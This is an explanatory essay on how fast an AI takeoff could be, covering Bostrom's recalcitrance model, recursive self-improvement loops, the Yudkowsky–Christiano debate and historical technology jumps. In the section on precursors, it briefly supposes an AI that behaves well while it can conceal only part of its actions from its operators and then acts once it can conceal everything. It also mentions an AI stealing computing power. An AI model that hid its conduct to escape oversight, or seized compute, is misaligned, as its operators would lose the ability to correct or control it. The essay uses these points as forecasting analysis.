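# How plausible is a fast AI takeoff, and which components of intelligence decide it

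## What a fast takeoff is

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" is the transition from AI that roughly matches human abilities to AI that far surpasses them. A fast takeoff takes days, weeks or a few months. A gradual takeoff takes years or decades, or at least involves no sudden jump. Takeoff speed is separate from when human-level AI arrives, which forecasters discuss as "timelines". Either kind of takeoff could follow an early or a late arrival.

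### How different authors measure it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff in 2008 on their shared blog. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go foom", meaning that one system would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The retrospective essay *Foom & Doom 1* describes the classic scenario as taking slightly longer (days, weeks, maybe months) and involving a small team with very little computing power.

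The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known classes of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the book, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A three-week takeoff falls between fast and moderate, though most people in the debate would call it fast.

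The start and end of a takeoff are both hard to define. Bostrom measures it from human-level AI to radical superintelligence. The LessWrong wiki entry *AI Takeoff* puts the end at the point when an AI is capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. The research group AI Impacts calls the criteria for a completed takeoff generally ambiguous, which seems right. The start is ambiguous too, because an AI can be far better than people at one kind of work and worse at another.

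Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, defines takeoff with a starting point that could in principle be measured. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Scott Alexander's review, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, reports a forecast of about three years for that period, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after it. The same forecast therefore gives a takeoff of up to about four years if measured from the 20% threshold, or less than one year if measured from when AI can do everything people do. Some of the difference between published estimates comes only from this choice of starting point.

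*Takeoff speeds*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), uses economic growth rather than a measure of intelligence. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A slow takeoff in this sense could take only five years, if the one-year doubling directly followed the four-year one, and would be moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

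### Speed, smoothness and effects on the world

People who call a takeoff fast may mean that capability rises quickly, that it jumps, or that life outside the laboratory changes quickly. A takeoff can be fast in one of these senses but not another. Suppose that on 1 January a company has an AI that does as much research as one skilled engineer, and that the amount it can do then doubles every week. By 12 March, ten weeks later, it does the work of about a thousand engineers. Its capability has risen quickly without jumping, since each day's system was about 10% more productive than the one before.

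Progress can also include a sudden jump without being a fast takeoff. An AI's output could stay flat for five years, triple overnight when someone finds a better training method, and then stay flat for another five. Alexander compares smooth but rapid progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is at nearly the same height as the point a millimetre away.

Smooth progress also gives less warning than one might hope. In an exchange about Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about how reassuring the idea is that a slightly weaker AI will always come before a very powerful one. Yudkowsky granted that some precursor nearly always exists. But the pile that almost sustained a nuclear chain reaction existed only an hour before the first reactor that did.

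How steep a rise looks also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that improves AI, uses chess to show that the same record can count as linear or exponential progress. The time horizon is a measure with more practical meaning. An AI model has a four-hour time horizon if it succeeds on about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes.

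In the invented timeline, the company may have sold nothing by 12 March, and economic statistics would not have changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages because AI can become this capable before it affects the outside world. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, which changes little if testing and approval take up nearly all the time. He expected world output to stay on its usual trend until a superintelligent AI acted directly on the world, so he thought Christiano's four-year doubling would never happen.

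*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that Christiano's test can come out "fast" even without anything so dramatic. Suppose AI produces a thousandth of world output, that part grows tenfold a year without a jump, and the rest stays constant. World output is then up about 1% after one year and 10% after two. It has doubled after three, and in the fourth year it grows more than fivefold. The first one-year doubling arrives with no four-year doubling before it, because the AI part began so small. The economic test is a good measure of how suddenly the world changes, but only indirect evidence of how suddenly AI changes.

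### The feedback loop

Most arguments for a fast takeoff rest on a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it accelerates and sustains itself, with each round speeding up the next, they call it an intelligence explosion. The loop already partly exists. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems.

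A self-improvement loop can be too weak to keep going, as an example in Kaj Sotala's summary of the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate shows. If a company's new tool improves one part of its work by 50%, and that part accounts for 5% of its performance, the company improves by only 2.5%, which may not be enough to produce the next improvement. If the part accounts for half, the gain is 25%. When the improved part is small, the rest of the work is the bottleneck, meaning the slowest necessary input, which limits the whole however fast the other inputs become. Experiments that have to run in real time are often suggested as a bottleneck. One way to look for bottlenecks, which came up in the 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, is to break intelligence into components and ask how quickly each could improve.

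Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish loops by what the AI improves:

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI. Much of the gain is in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of AI performance that a given amount of computation yields. A method that reaches the same test score with a tenth of the computation raises it tenfold.
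- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of the semiconductor companies. Better chips then run more and better AI, which does more chip research.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and the chips, and also mine and transport the raw materials. This draws in much of the industrial economy.

The loops run at very different speeds. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated that the main delay in the software loop was about three months, the time it then took to train a new leading model. Installing new technology in chip factories and then making a stock of new chips takes many months, and building a factory takes years. They expect AI to take over the work in the same order, starting with software because it is entirely virtual and AI companies can most easily automate their own workflows. Chip production would come later because it requires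 advanced robots.

These delays matter because each improvement must go round the loop before the next can build on it. If each round takes three months and doubles the AI's capability, a thousandfold gain needs ten rounds, or two and a half years. To fit the same gain into three months, each round would have to take about nine days or deliver far more than a doubling. Davidson and colleagues consider Bostrom's minutes-to-days takeoff very unlikely because of these delays and the limited supply of computation. These constraints are a much weaker objection to a takeoff lasting months, because fine-tuning an existing model takes far less time than training a new one. Davidson and colleagues find a large software explosion over months fairly plausible.

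Whether a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly returns diminish. Each further unit of effort produces less improvement than the last, usually because researchers find the easy ideas first. This alone does not prevent an explosion, since better AI also supplies more effort. If doubling the effort that goes into a loop more than doubles the output, the next doubling arrives sooner than the last, and progress accelerates. If it less than doubles the output, progress slows again after the initial boost from automation.

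Davidson and colleagues give very rough odds that each loop would pass this threshold without help from the others: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. Chip production, the loop most likely to sustain itself, is also the slowest. A fast takeoff that starts from today's industry depends mainly on the software loop.

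### Why the speed matters

The speed of takeoff determines how much time people have to notice it and respond. Governments could pass laws, see how they work and amend them during a takeoff that lasts decades, but in one that lasts a few weeks they could do little except carry out existing plans. People may also have less time than the full length of the takeoff, because it may not be visible at first. In the 2008 debate, Hanson remarked that if a foom took two years and became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years may be difficult but has been done before.

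*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that if rapid self-improvement makes each new model a much larger step than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones replace them. A company a few months behind the leader would also be much further behind in capability than it would be at an ordinary pace of progress, which makes it more likely that one developer ends up with most of the power.

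Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, including time horizons and the share of AI research done by AI. An inspector who visited the invented company each December would see a system about as productive as one engineer on one visit, and return a year later to find that the ten-week climb had ended nine months earlier.

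## The case for a fast takeoff

The argument for a fast takeoff starts from the observation that designing machines is intellectual work. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the more specific idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 work by I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its best-known form.

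Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than any person could. The new machine could then design an even better one, and people would fall far behind. Good therefore thought people would need to invent nothing after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vernor Vinge quotes this proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

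Good's premises do not guarantee an intelligence explosion, though he called it unquestionable. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. After 25 generations, capability has risen more than tenfold and is still climbing. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, even though every machine designs a better one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes the missing premise from the philosopher David Chalmers, that an increase in intelligence has to bring an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's argument also leaves out how long a generation lasts.

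### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom turned the question into one about rates. In the model that *Superintelligence 6* summarises, the rate at which intelligence increases equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

Optimization power (O) is the amount of skilled effort applied to improving the system. Recalcitrance (R) is the amount of that effort needed for a given improvement, so it rises when returns diminish. Bostrom gives no units for these quantities, and the equation cannot predict a date, but it shows how the shape of a takeoff depends on recalcitrance.

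Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself and puts all its intelligence into the task, so that O equals I. Let I start at 1 and R at 10, so the AI initially improves by 0.1 a month. The table shows how many months each doubling takes.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Rises in proportion (10 × I) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
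| Rises with the square (10 × I²) | 15 | 60 | 240 |
| Falls in proportion (10 ÷ I) | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential, because an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and the AI gains 0.1 a month indefinitely. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, derives this linear case as an objection to Bostrom, because it produces no intelligence explosion. If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, progress slows. If it rises with the square root of intelligence, which is between the constant and proportional cases, the first three doublings take about 8, 12 and 17 months. The AI then gains more each month, but its growth stays slower than exponential.

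If recalcitrance falls as in the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take ten months in total, at which point the formula gives infinite intelligence. A real system would reach physical limits first, but it would approach them abruptly.

Bostrom accepts that recalcitrance can rise because people often make the easiest improvements first, although Benthall wrote that Bostrom does not mention this possibility. Bostrom compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy and the middle is hard, but the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain. The speed of takeoff depends on which of these stages AI research is in when AI reaches human level.

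Bostrom's worked example assumes falling recalcitrance. With constant effort from human researchers, the AI's capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace for hardware and software combined. From the point when the AI contributes as much effort as all the people do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months. Bostrom's classification makes this a moderate takeoff, but most of the gain comes at the end. The first tenfold gain takes about 15.5 months, and the remaining hundredfold gain takes less than 2.5 months.

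### Why recalcitrance might be low

Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI might be unusually easy to improve just as it reaches human level. One is spare hardware. If computers keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence remain elusive, there may be far more computing power than one copy of the AI needs by the time someone finds those algorithms. Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom call this surplus a "computing overhang" in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014). Copies of the AI could fill the spare machines and soon outnumber people, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. The size of the surplus depends on how much hardware the AI initially uses. Bostrom estimates that a project whose AI runs on a PC could scale it up thousands of times for a million dollars, whereas an AI that already fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale.

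Text that an AI has not yet read could have a similar effect. Bostrom imagines an AI that understands text about as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed and has an excellent memory. It knows much less than an adult, so its overall ability is roughly human. Within a few weeks it reads everything in the Library of Congress and knows more than any person, without any change to its algorithms. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace replies that developers would probably have used up spare hardware and readable text before their AI reached human level.

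A missing insight is harder to rule out this way, because nobody can use an idea before having it. If every part of a general intelligence is ready except one, an AI could stay below human level for years and then go far past it in a single step. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that the missing part is a more brain-like way of learning.

Some of Bostrom's arguments are about progress that people fail to notice. He describes an AI that has a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. If the specialised part stays at 50 on some test while the general part starts at 10 and gains 10 points a month, the AI's overall score stays at 50 for four months. It then rises by 10 points a month, although nobody is working any harder. A participant in the reading group behind *Superintelligence 6* objected that recalcitrance, the difficulty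 of improving the system, only looks high in this example, since the general part was equally easy to improve all along. The example therefore suggests that fast progress could surprise people, but it doesn't show that improvement gets easier at human level.

Yudkowsky argues that people exaggerate the differences in intelligence between humans. The brains of the village idiot and Einstein are nearly the same compared with those of a mouse or a chimpanzee, though people tend to place the two at opposite ends of the scale. An AI that improves steadily could therefore look stupid for decades and then quickly go from below the least able person to above the most able one.

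### Why effort would jump

Takeoff could also be fast with constant or slowly rising recalcitrance, if optimization power grows quickly enough. Bostrom expects an AI that reaches human level to first attract money, researchers and computers, and later to supply most of the optimization power itself. He calls it the "crossover" when the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined.

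The AI's share of the work matters because improving the AI increases only the AI's contribution. Suppose people contribute 100 units of effort. If the AI contributes 1 unit and then doubles its ability, total effort rises from 101 to 102, or about 1%. If it contributes 100 units, the same doubling raises the total by half. If it contributes 10,000, the total almost doubles.

Most companies are far from crossover, because their products help with only a small part of their own work. Grace's *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google, whose staff would save very little time if its search engine became 10% faster. To reach crossover, Google would need products that do most of its own work.

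Grace also rewrites Bostrom's argument as ten steps, adding assumptions that it seems to need. Grace considers the most controversial assumption to be that either rapid progress before crossover produces explosive growth by itself, or crossover comes soon after human level. Another assumption is that recalcitrance does not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. Bostrom is unsure about the shape of the recalcitrance curve. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but does not rule out a slow one.

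### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky asks how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, for example by writing better algorithms or by earning money to rent more computers. To show why small differences in these returns matter, he describes the first artificial nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits an atom leads to the release of more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one further neutron, and dies out if the average is below one.

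Each fission in the Chicago reactor caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because the reaction could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had produced that average on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time between rounds of reinvestment therefore matters as much as the return on each round. An AI that can improve its own code today does not need to wait for a new chip factory. If it could earn a return of 0.1% an hour and reinvest it every hour for a year, it would multiply its capability about 6,300 times, compared with 100 times for a hundredfold return that arrives once a year.

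Yudkowsky contrasts this with a scenario he calls an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science become exponentially harder as they get larger, so ten times the computing power may bring only a small fixed gain. If intelligence works this way, an AI that used each gain to improve itself would improve less each time and soon almost stop. Yudkowsky doubts that it does, mainly because of how the human brain evolved.

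### The evidence from human evolution

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same anatomy, apart from a larger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small adjustments. Yet only humans have landed on the Moon, so this large a difference in ability did not require a brain a hundred times larger. Later improvements also did not take evolution much longer than earlier ones. Yudkowsky argues that our ancestors' brain size, plotted over time, looks like a straight line or a curve that bends slightly upwards. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the curve would have flattened.

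He also argues from the energy the human brain uses, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation allows the brain to do the same work on 19%. If additional thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that uses less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that better "algorithms" in the brain must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

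The mathematics of natural selection limits how far the benefit of each improvement to the brain could have fallen. A mutation that increases reproductive success by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population. In a population of 500,000, this takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.03%, the chance falls to about 0.06% and the time rises to about 87,500 generations, or roughly two million years. If the benefit of each improvement had dropped a hundredfold, the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped.

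In Bostrom's equation, natural selection counts as an outside source of effort, and it did not improve as brains did. If steady effort produced steady gains, recalcitrance did not rise. An AI that faced the same recalcitrance but supplied its own growing effort would improve exponentially. Yudkowsky adds that the task should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can plan ahead. Evolution, for example, has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because a half-formed wheel is useless to an animal.

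Culture may explain more of the gap between people and chimpanzees than individual intelligence does. People talk, write and build on the discoveries of earlier generations. Once a species can do this, even a small advantage in intelligence could lead to an enormous difference in achievement. But a species can acquire language only once, so a further improvement in intelligence need not produce another jump as large. A separate objection, from Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so their failure to develop it is poor evidence of how hard that ability was to evolve. AI developers already select their systems for usefulness, so they are less likely to leave such a valuable ability undeveloped.

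Yudkowsky accepts that language was a threshold, but doubts that people have received all the benefits of crossing it. Copies of an AI, for example, might transfer complete skills to one another, which people cannot do. He thinks such a young species is more likely to be 10% or 0.03% of the way past the threshold than 99%. He also accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger among our ancestors. This would mean that the human brain took more selection to produce than the timeline suggests, and that each unit of selection improved it less. But the mathematics of mutations still means that these returns cannot have fallen very far.

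These replies are fairly convincing evidence that improvement need not become much harder just above human level, but they are much weaker evidence for a takeoff in weeks. Constant recalcitrance implies exponential growth, but a doubling could take a day or a decade, and we cannot infer which from the fossil record. Today's AI systems also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they already have much of the benefit that culture gave to people.

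### AI that automates AI research

Good's machine surpasses people at everything before it starts an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thinks an explosion requires far less, since natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to write a computer science paper. As an upper limit on what is required, he imagines an AI with the mathematician John von Neumann's talent, working on computer science faster than any person and pursuing many lines of research in parallel. It would not need to be charming or good at politics. If this AI could not design something better than itself, people could not either.

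In 2025 and 2026, the argument usually takes a narrower form. A company's AI gradually takes over its researchers' work, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The next model comes out of an ordinary training run, so no single program has to rewrite itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe this software loop.

Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers trains a model that can do the whole job of any one of them, and has enough chips to run 100,000 copies. Its research workforce grows about a hundredfold as soon as the copies start working. This is a new version of the argument from spare hardware, in which the chips were being used for training rather than sitting idle. Training a large model takes so much more computation than running one copy that the same chips can support a very large workforce. The laboratory may also be much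 closer to crossover than Google is in Grace's example, because its product can do the laboratory's main work, which is research.

A hundred times as many AI researchers would not necessarily make progress a hundred times as fast. Running the copies would use chips that are also needed for experiments, and good ideas may become harder to find. Formal models of a software intelligence explosion are attempts to calculate whether the extra research effort would outweigh these problems.

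Much of the argument is about particular components of intelligence. An AI needs skill at AI research to start the loop, and Benthall similarly argues that the only abilities that matter for an explosion are those that help a system increase its intelligence. The jump in effort depends on the speed and number of the copies. Bostrom's library example depends on memory and learning, and Byrnes's missing insight also concerns learning. Bostrom's equation has a single value for recalcitrance, but each of these components could have its own. Buying more chips might double the number of copies in a month, while a better way of learning takes years to find.

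The claim that AI can go far beyond human level concerns intelligence as a whole. Yudkowsky's argument for it is that the human brain is badly suited to much of what people now do with it. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and scientists do computer science with brains that evolved largely for outwitting other people. But some components of intelligence have obvious ceilings. For example, a calculator that never makes a mistake cannot become more accurate.

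The argument also assumes that progress in AI research carries over to other fields. An AI could become extremely good at designing training methods, but its successors could still be mediocre at biology or military strategy because they lack the data or experience to learn them. The software loop might then run very quickly without producing an AI that is far superhuman in general.

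## The case against a fast takeoff

People doubt a fast takeoff for two different reasons. Some expect AI to improve very quickly but without a sudden break, so that very capable AI is in wide use before anyone builds superintelligent AI. Others expect limits on research, on computers or on intelligence itself to keep AI from improving that quickly.

### A slightly weaker AI comes first

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* argues for rapid but continuous change. A slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the best version, so somebody usually builds it first. Christiano also thinks that an AI slightly worse than a superintelligent one would change the world nearly as much. So before there is an AI that is excellent at improving AI, companies will already be using a mediocre one, and research will already be moving fast when the excellent one arrives.

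One argument against a fast takeoff is that, for it to come without warning, every investor would have to miss an earlier chance at enormous profits. If a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less capable one that transformed the economy, and would have profited from it for those six months.

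In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky about how fast a continuous takeoff would be, Christiano started from the point when AI contributes about as much as people do and asked how long AI would then take to become twice as useful. If AI has been improving smoothly, the doubling time cannot suddenly shrink when AI reaches that point, and Christiano guessed it would be about a year rather than weeks. Later doublings would come sooner. AI that had doubled the pace of research might double it again after six months and once more after another three, so research would reach eight times its original pace nine months after the first doubling.

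Christiano therefore expects a very fast ending too, and differs from Yudkowsky mainly over how much AI will already have changed the world by then. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He thinks it would be very likely if people could not or would not use AI for AI research and then one day started. AI companies already use AI for this, so that condition is not met.

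Some people are optimistic about AI safety because they expect this kind of gradual change. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare arguments from a large set of podcast interviews. In one of them, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that catastrophic risks are manageable because development is gradual and countermeasures follow each breakthrough. LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about what AI could do at the time and considered human extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed partly about how fast capability will arrive.

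### Resources that developers would already have used

Grace uses a similar idea to answer Bostrom's point about spare hardware and unread text. An AI that reads extremely fast would probably have reached human level by reading most of the internet, and developers would already have bought any cheap, useful extra computers for weaker systems. Grace has largely been right about text, because language models were trained on enormous amounts of it long before they could do most human work.

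The 2018 essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* adds that we should measure the time between one version of an AI and a more capable one, rather than the time an AI takes to absorb a library. Fast reading does little to shorten the time between versions if nobody yet knows how to design the better one.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that a weak AI may be unable to use some resources. A system that cannot follow an argument gains little from a philosophy book, even after many readings. A human-level AI might also acquire new resources by earning money or stealing computing power. That would matter a lot to a small project but much less to a laboratory that already runs some of the world's largest data centres. Grace's objection also does little to weaken the newer version of the hardware argument, in which the training chips become free to run copies of the finished AI.

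### Precursors that change little

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems nearly always come first, but he doesn't think they have to matter much, because an AI could have 19 of the 20 ideas behind a superintelligent one and far less than 95% of its ability. He told Christiano that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added only a little to existing techniques but broke the trend in how well computers played. He also asked for an example of an earlier company that had 95% of Amazon's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much, or of a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

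A small difference in ability can also completely change an AI's behaviour. Suppose an AI wants to do something that its operators would stop. If it can conceal only 95% of what it does, it has good reason to behave well and wait. A slightly better AI that can conceal everything has no such reason. The system would seem harmless to its operators until it acted.

In his third reply, he returns to the nuclear reactor to discuss self-improvement. If each round of a process multiplies its output by 0.999, the output shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 rounds, but if each round multiplies it by 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. An AI that is mediocre at self-improvement could therefore come only a month, or even an hour, before one that is excellent at it.

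Christiano answers that a sudden gain was easy to make in Go because few people had spent much money on it. He guesses that progress in Go would look smooth after allowing for the change from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He expects companies to have spent trillions of dollars on AI before it becomes transformative, which would leave few cheap improvements for one team to find.

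His answer to the reactor comparison is that AI joins a research effort that people already sustain. If people double AI's capability every year, he argues, AI should overtake them when it can improve itself about as fast as they can, not only once it can double its own capability in ten seconds. This seems right for an ordinary company in which people and AI work together. When the loop passed its threshold there, existing progress would speed up modestly. The reactor is a better model of an AI that improves itself with little outside help.

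### Possible thresholds

The disagreement then depends on whether some ability appears suddenly and makes many others possible. Christiano dismisses the gap between chimpanzees and people as evidence for this, because evolution was not selecting for technology. Yudkowsky replies that the gap is still evidence of what is possible. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other people could also build nuclear power stations, and evolution produced them by adding a fairly small number of genes to a chimpanzee-like animal. He concludes that some small changes in design bring a huge range of abilities at once.

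Christiano expects developers to find such a change early because, if general intelligence is extremely useful, they will accept a slow, expensive and stupid version long before they can build a good one. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true", but doubted that the stupid version would stay stupid for long once its developers gave it a hundred times as much computing power.

A contributor to a forum discussion of Christiano's essay suggested that the threshold might be knowing how to learn. In the contributor's example, many copies of a 12-year-old who spent a thousand years reading the internet without ageing might never produce useful research, because they would believe bad sources and organise their work poorly. Copies of the same person at 19 might just manage it, since they could judge what to read next and notice when a plan was failing. If so, a system that gains almost nothing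 from the internet would need only modestly better judgement to gain enormously. The contributor admitted that the change between those ages might instead be gradual.

The same contributor pointed out that a takeoff could look sudden even without a threshold, because laboratories release new systems at intervals. If they release one every two months and progress is steep enough, each system could be far more capable than the one before.

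*Foom & Doom 1* makes a newer threshold argument about AI that does not learn by imitating people. It claims that making such a system "relevant at all" is only slightly easier than making it superintelligent. Language models became useful early because they copy human writing, and a system without that help might be useless until it is nearly superhuman. One commenter replied that developers could combine almost any new method with imitation, or with existing language models, and so get something useful much sooner. This reply is strong if the methods combine easily, but nobody can tell whether they will because the new method does not exist yet.

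### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano and Yudkowsky both appeal to history, which AI Impacts tried to check systematically in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020). Its researchers collected data on 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record of 600 has been rising by two a year, for example, and five years later it reaches 800, the 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the new record came 95 years early.

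Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a century. Many of these came from patchy data in which the earlier trend was unclear. Ten events caused clear jumps of a century or more in 12 of the trends, or about a third. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat that share as a rough upper limit on how common jumps are.

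Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events. They were:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first two transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures

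Several of these involved a threshold in something other than the quantity on the graph. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 they managed it, and beat the fastest ships by a factor of about four. Nuclear weapons also crossed a threshold, and the jump was larger. Over roughly a thousand years, conventional explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

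These examples give some support to each side. Jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well it did its main job. That fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying hardest to improve. But fast progress often continued after a jump. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. So if AI did jump, we would have good reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

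Large jumps were rare for any particular technology. Grace puts the average at about 0.001 per trend per year, or roughly a 1% chance in a decade. The only two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, as the second survey's author supposed in one comparison, the share falls to 8%.

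All this is decent evidence against a sudden break in AI progress, but much weaker evidence against a takeoff that accelerates smoothly, because these surveys looked for departures from a trend. For example, the Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of steady exponential growth in ship size. But warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship size then stopped following the curve, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

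### Growth that has to continue

People who expect limits think something similar will happen to AI. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than humans. Even exponential growth is too slow for the usual story of a fast takeoff. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years.

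Thorstad first objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, because many things grow explosively for a while and then stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

The evidence for continued acceleration is thin in places. Chalmers claims that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines. To support this, he compares Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, and they did not invent computers.

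But about ten quick doublings would be enough for a fast takeoff, so growth does not have to continue forever or head towards infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* finds that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each round of improvement would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so ruling out infinite growth does not rule out very fast growth.

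### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easy fish near the surface first and the ones that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but each doubling at the end of that period took 18 times as much research effort as one at the start. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who is doing the research.

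Diminishing returns slow an explosion only if they outpace the growth in research effort. Better AI adds to that effort, unlike better drugs. Judging by the chip figures, the extra effort needed might be small. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last. At that rate, the eleventh doubling would take less than four times as much effort as the first. If AI research had the same returns, and each doubling of AI's ability increased research effort by more than 14%, progress would speed up.

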